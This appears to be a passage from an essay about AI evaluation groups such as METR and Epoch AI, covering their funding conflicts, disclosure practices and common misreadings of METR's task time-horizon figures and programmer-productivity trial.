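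METR takes free computing credits from the major AI companies but no money. That removes one conflict of interest, but METR still needs their cooperation. Epoch AI may also depend on companies more for access than for income, since its client fees seem to be small. In June 2025, Epoch hesitated to test models before release because confidentiality agreements might prevent it from sharing what it learned, but it has since done so with GPT-5.4. A company that disliked a result could withhold its next model from evaluators until launch day.

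Epoch AI invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares. It argues that this will give it more money if AI booms, when its work will matter most. The reasoning is sound, but it also means the organisation profits from the boom it reports on.

Its main safeguard is disclosure, which goes further than many research organisations' but has limits:

| What Epoch AI does | What readers still can't check |
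|---|---|
| Lists donations of $70,000 or more | Smaller gifts, and the size of one listed donation |
| Lists clients, but may omit work worth less than $30,000 | How much each client paid |
| Considers whether it will have full editorial independence before accepting a client | Private reports, and projects it never proposed |
| Discloses that it owns AI and semiconductor shares | How much it owns |

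Disclosing a conflict of interest lets readers know about it but doesn't remove it. More donors would make Epoch AI less dependent on one funder, and outsiders can rerun analyses of the public data to look for errors. Neither would help with confidential work, where readers have to trust Epoch AI.

### Misread figures

People can also do harm with accurate data by treating an uncertain or outdated figure as settled. The Institute for Progress report, for example, used an outdated doubling time. The error did not affect the report's advice to prepare early, but it might affect a schedule for carrying out that advice.

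The New York Times article in The Star is another example. It warns that optimists, safety advocates and company executives have drawn conclusions that METR's chart does not support. But it says the chart tracks the length of task that agents can complete "reliably", when METR's main figure is the length at which they fail half the time. A manager who believed the article might give a 16-hour job to an agent with a 16-hour horizon and expect it to succeed.

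METR can't yet publish a time horizon for jobs that must almost never fail. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with errors in fewer than 1% of the tasks. If 2% were broken, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and its 99% horizon would appear to be zero.

People can also generalise too far from the chart. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus objected that social media posts had applied a finding about software tasks to all tasks. METR's own staff share some of this concern. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes one of them, Sydney Von Arx, as saying that people are "reading too much into the graph". Witkin also blames experts for too easily accepting flawed research that looks rigorous and fits their beliefs.

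Some sceptics made a similar mistake when they took METR's trial, in which AI tools slowed programmers down, as proof that AI coding was mostly hype. By February 2026, METR estimated that the tools probably made programmers about 20% faster. The original result may well have been right for the programmers and tools in the trial, but it was weak evidence about the tools available a year later.

Withholding the data would not prevent such errors, because people would rely more on anecdotes and companies' claims. Researchers can make some errors less likely by stating the test conditions with the number. "A 50% horizon of 16 hours on software tasks, measured in March 2026" is clumsy, but a journalist who copied it would be much less likely to mislead a manager.
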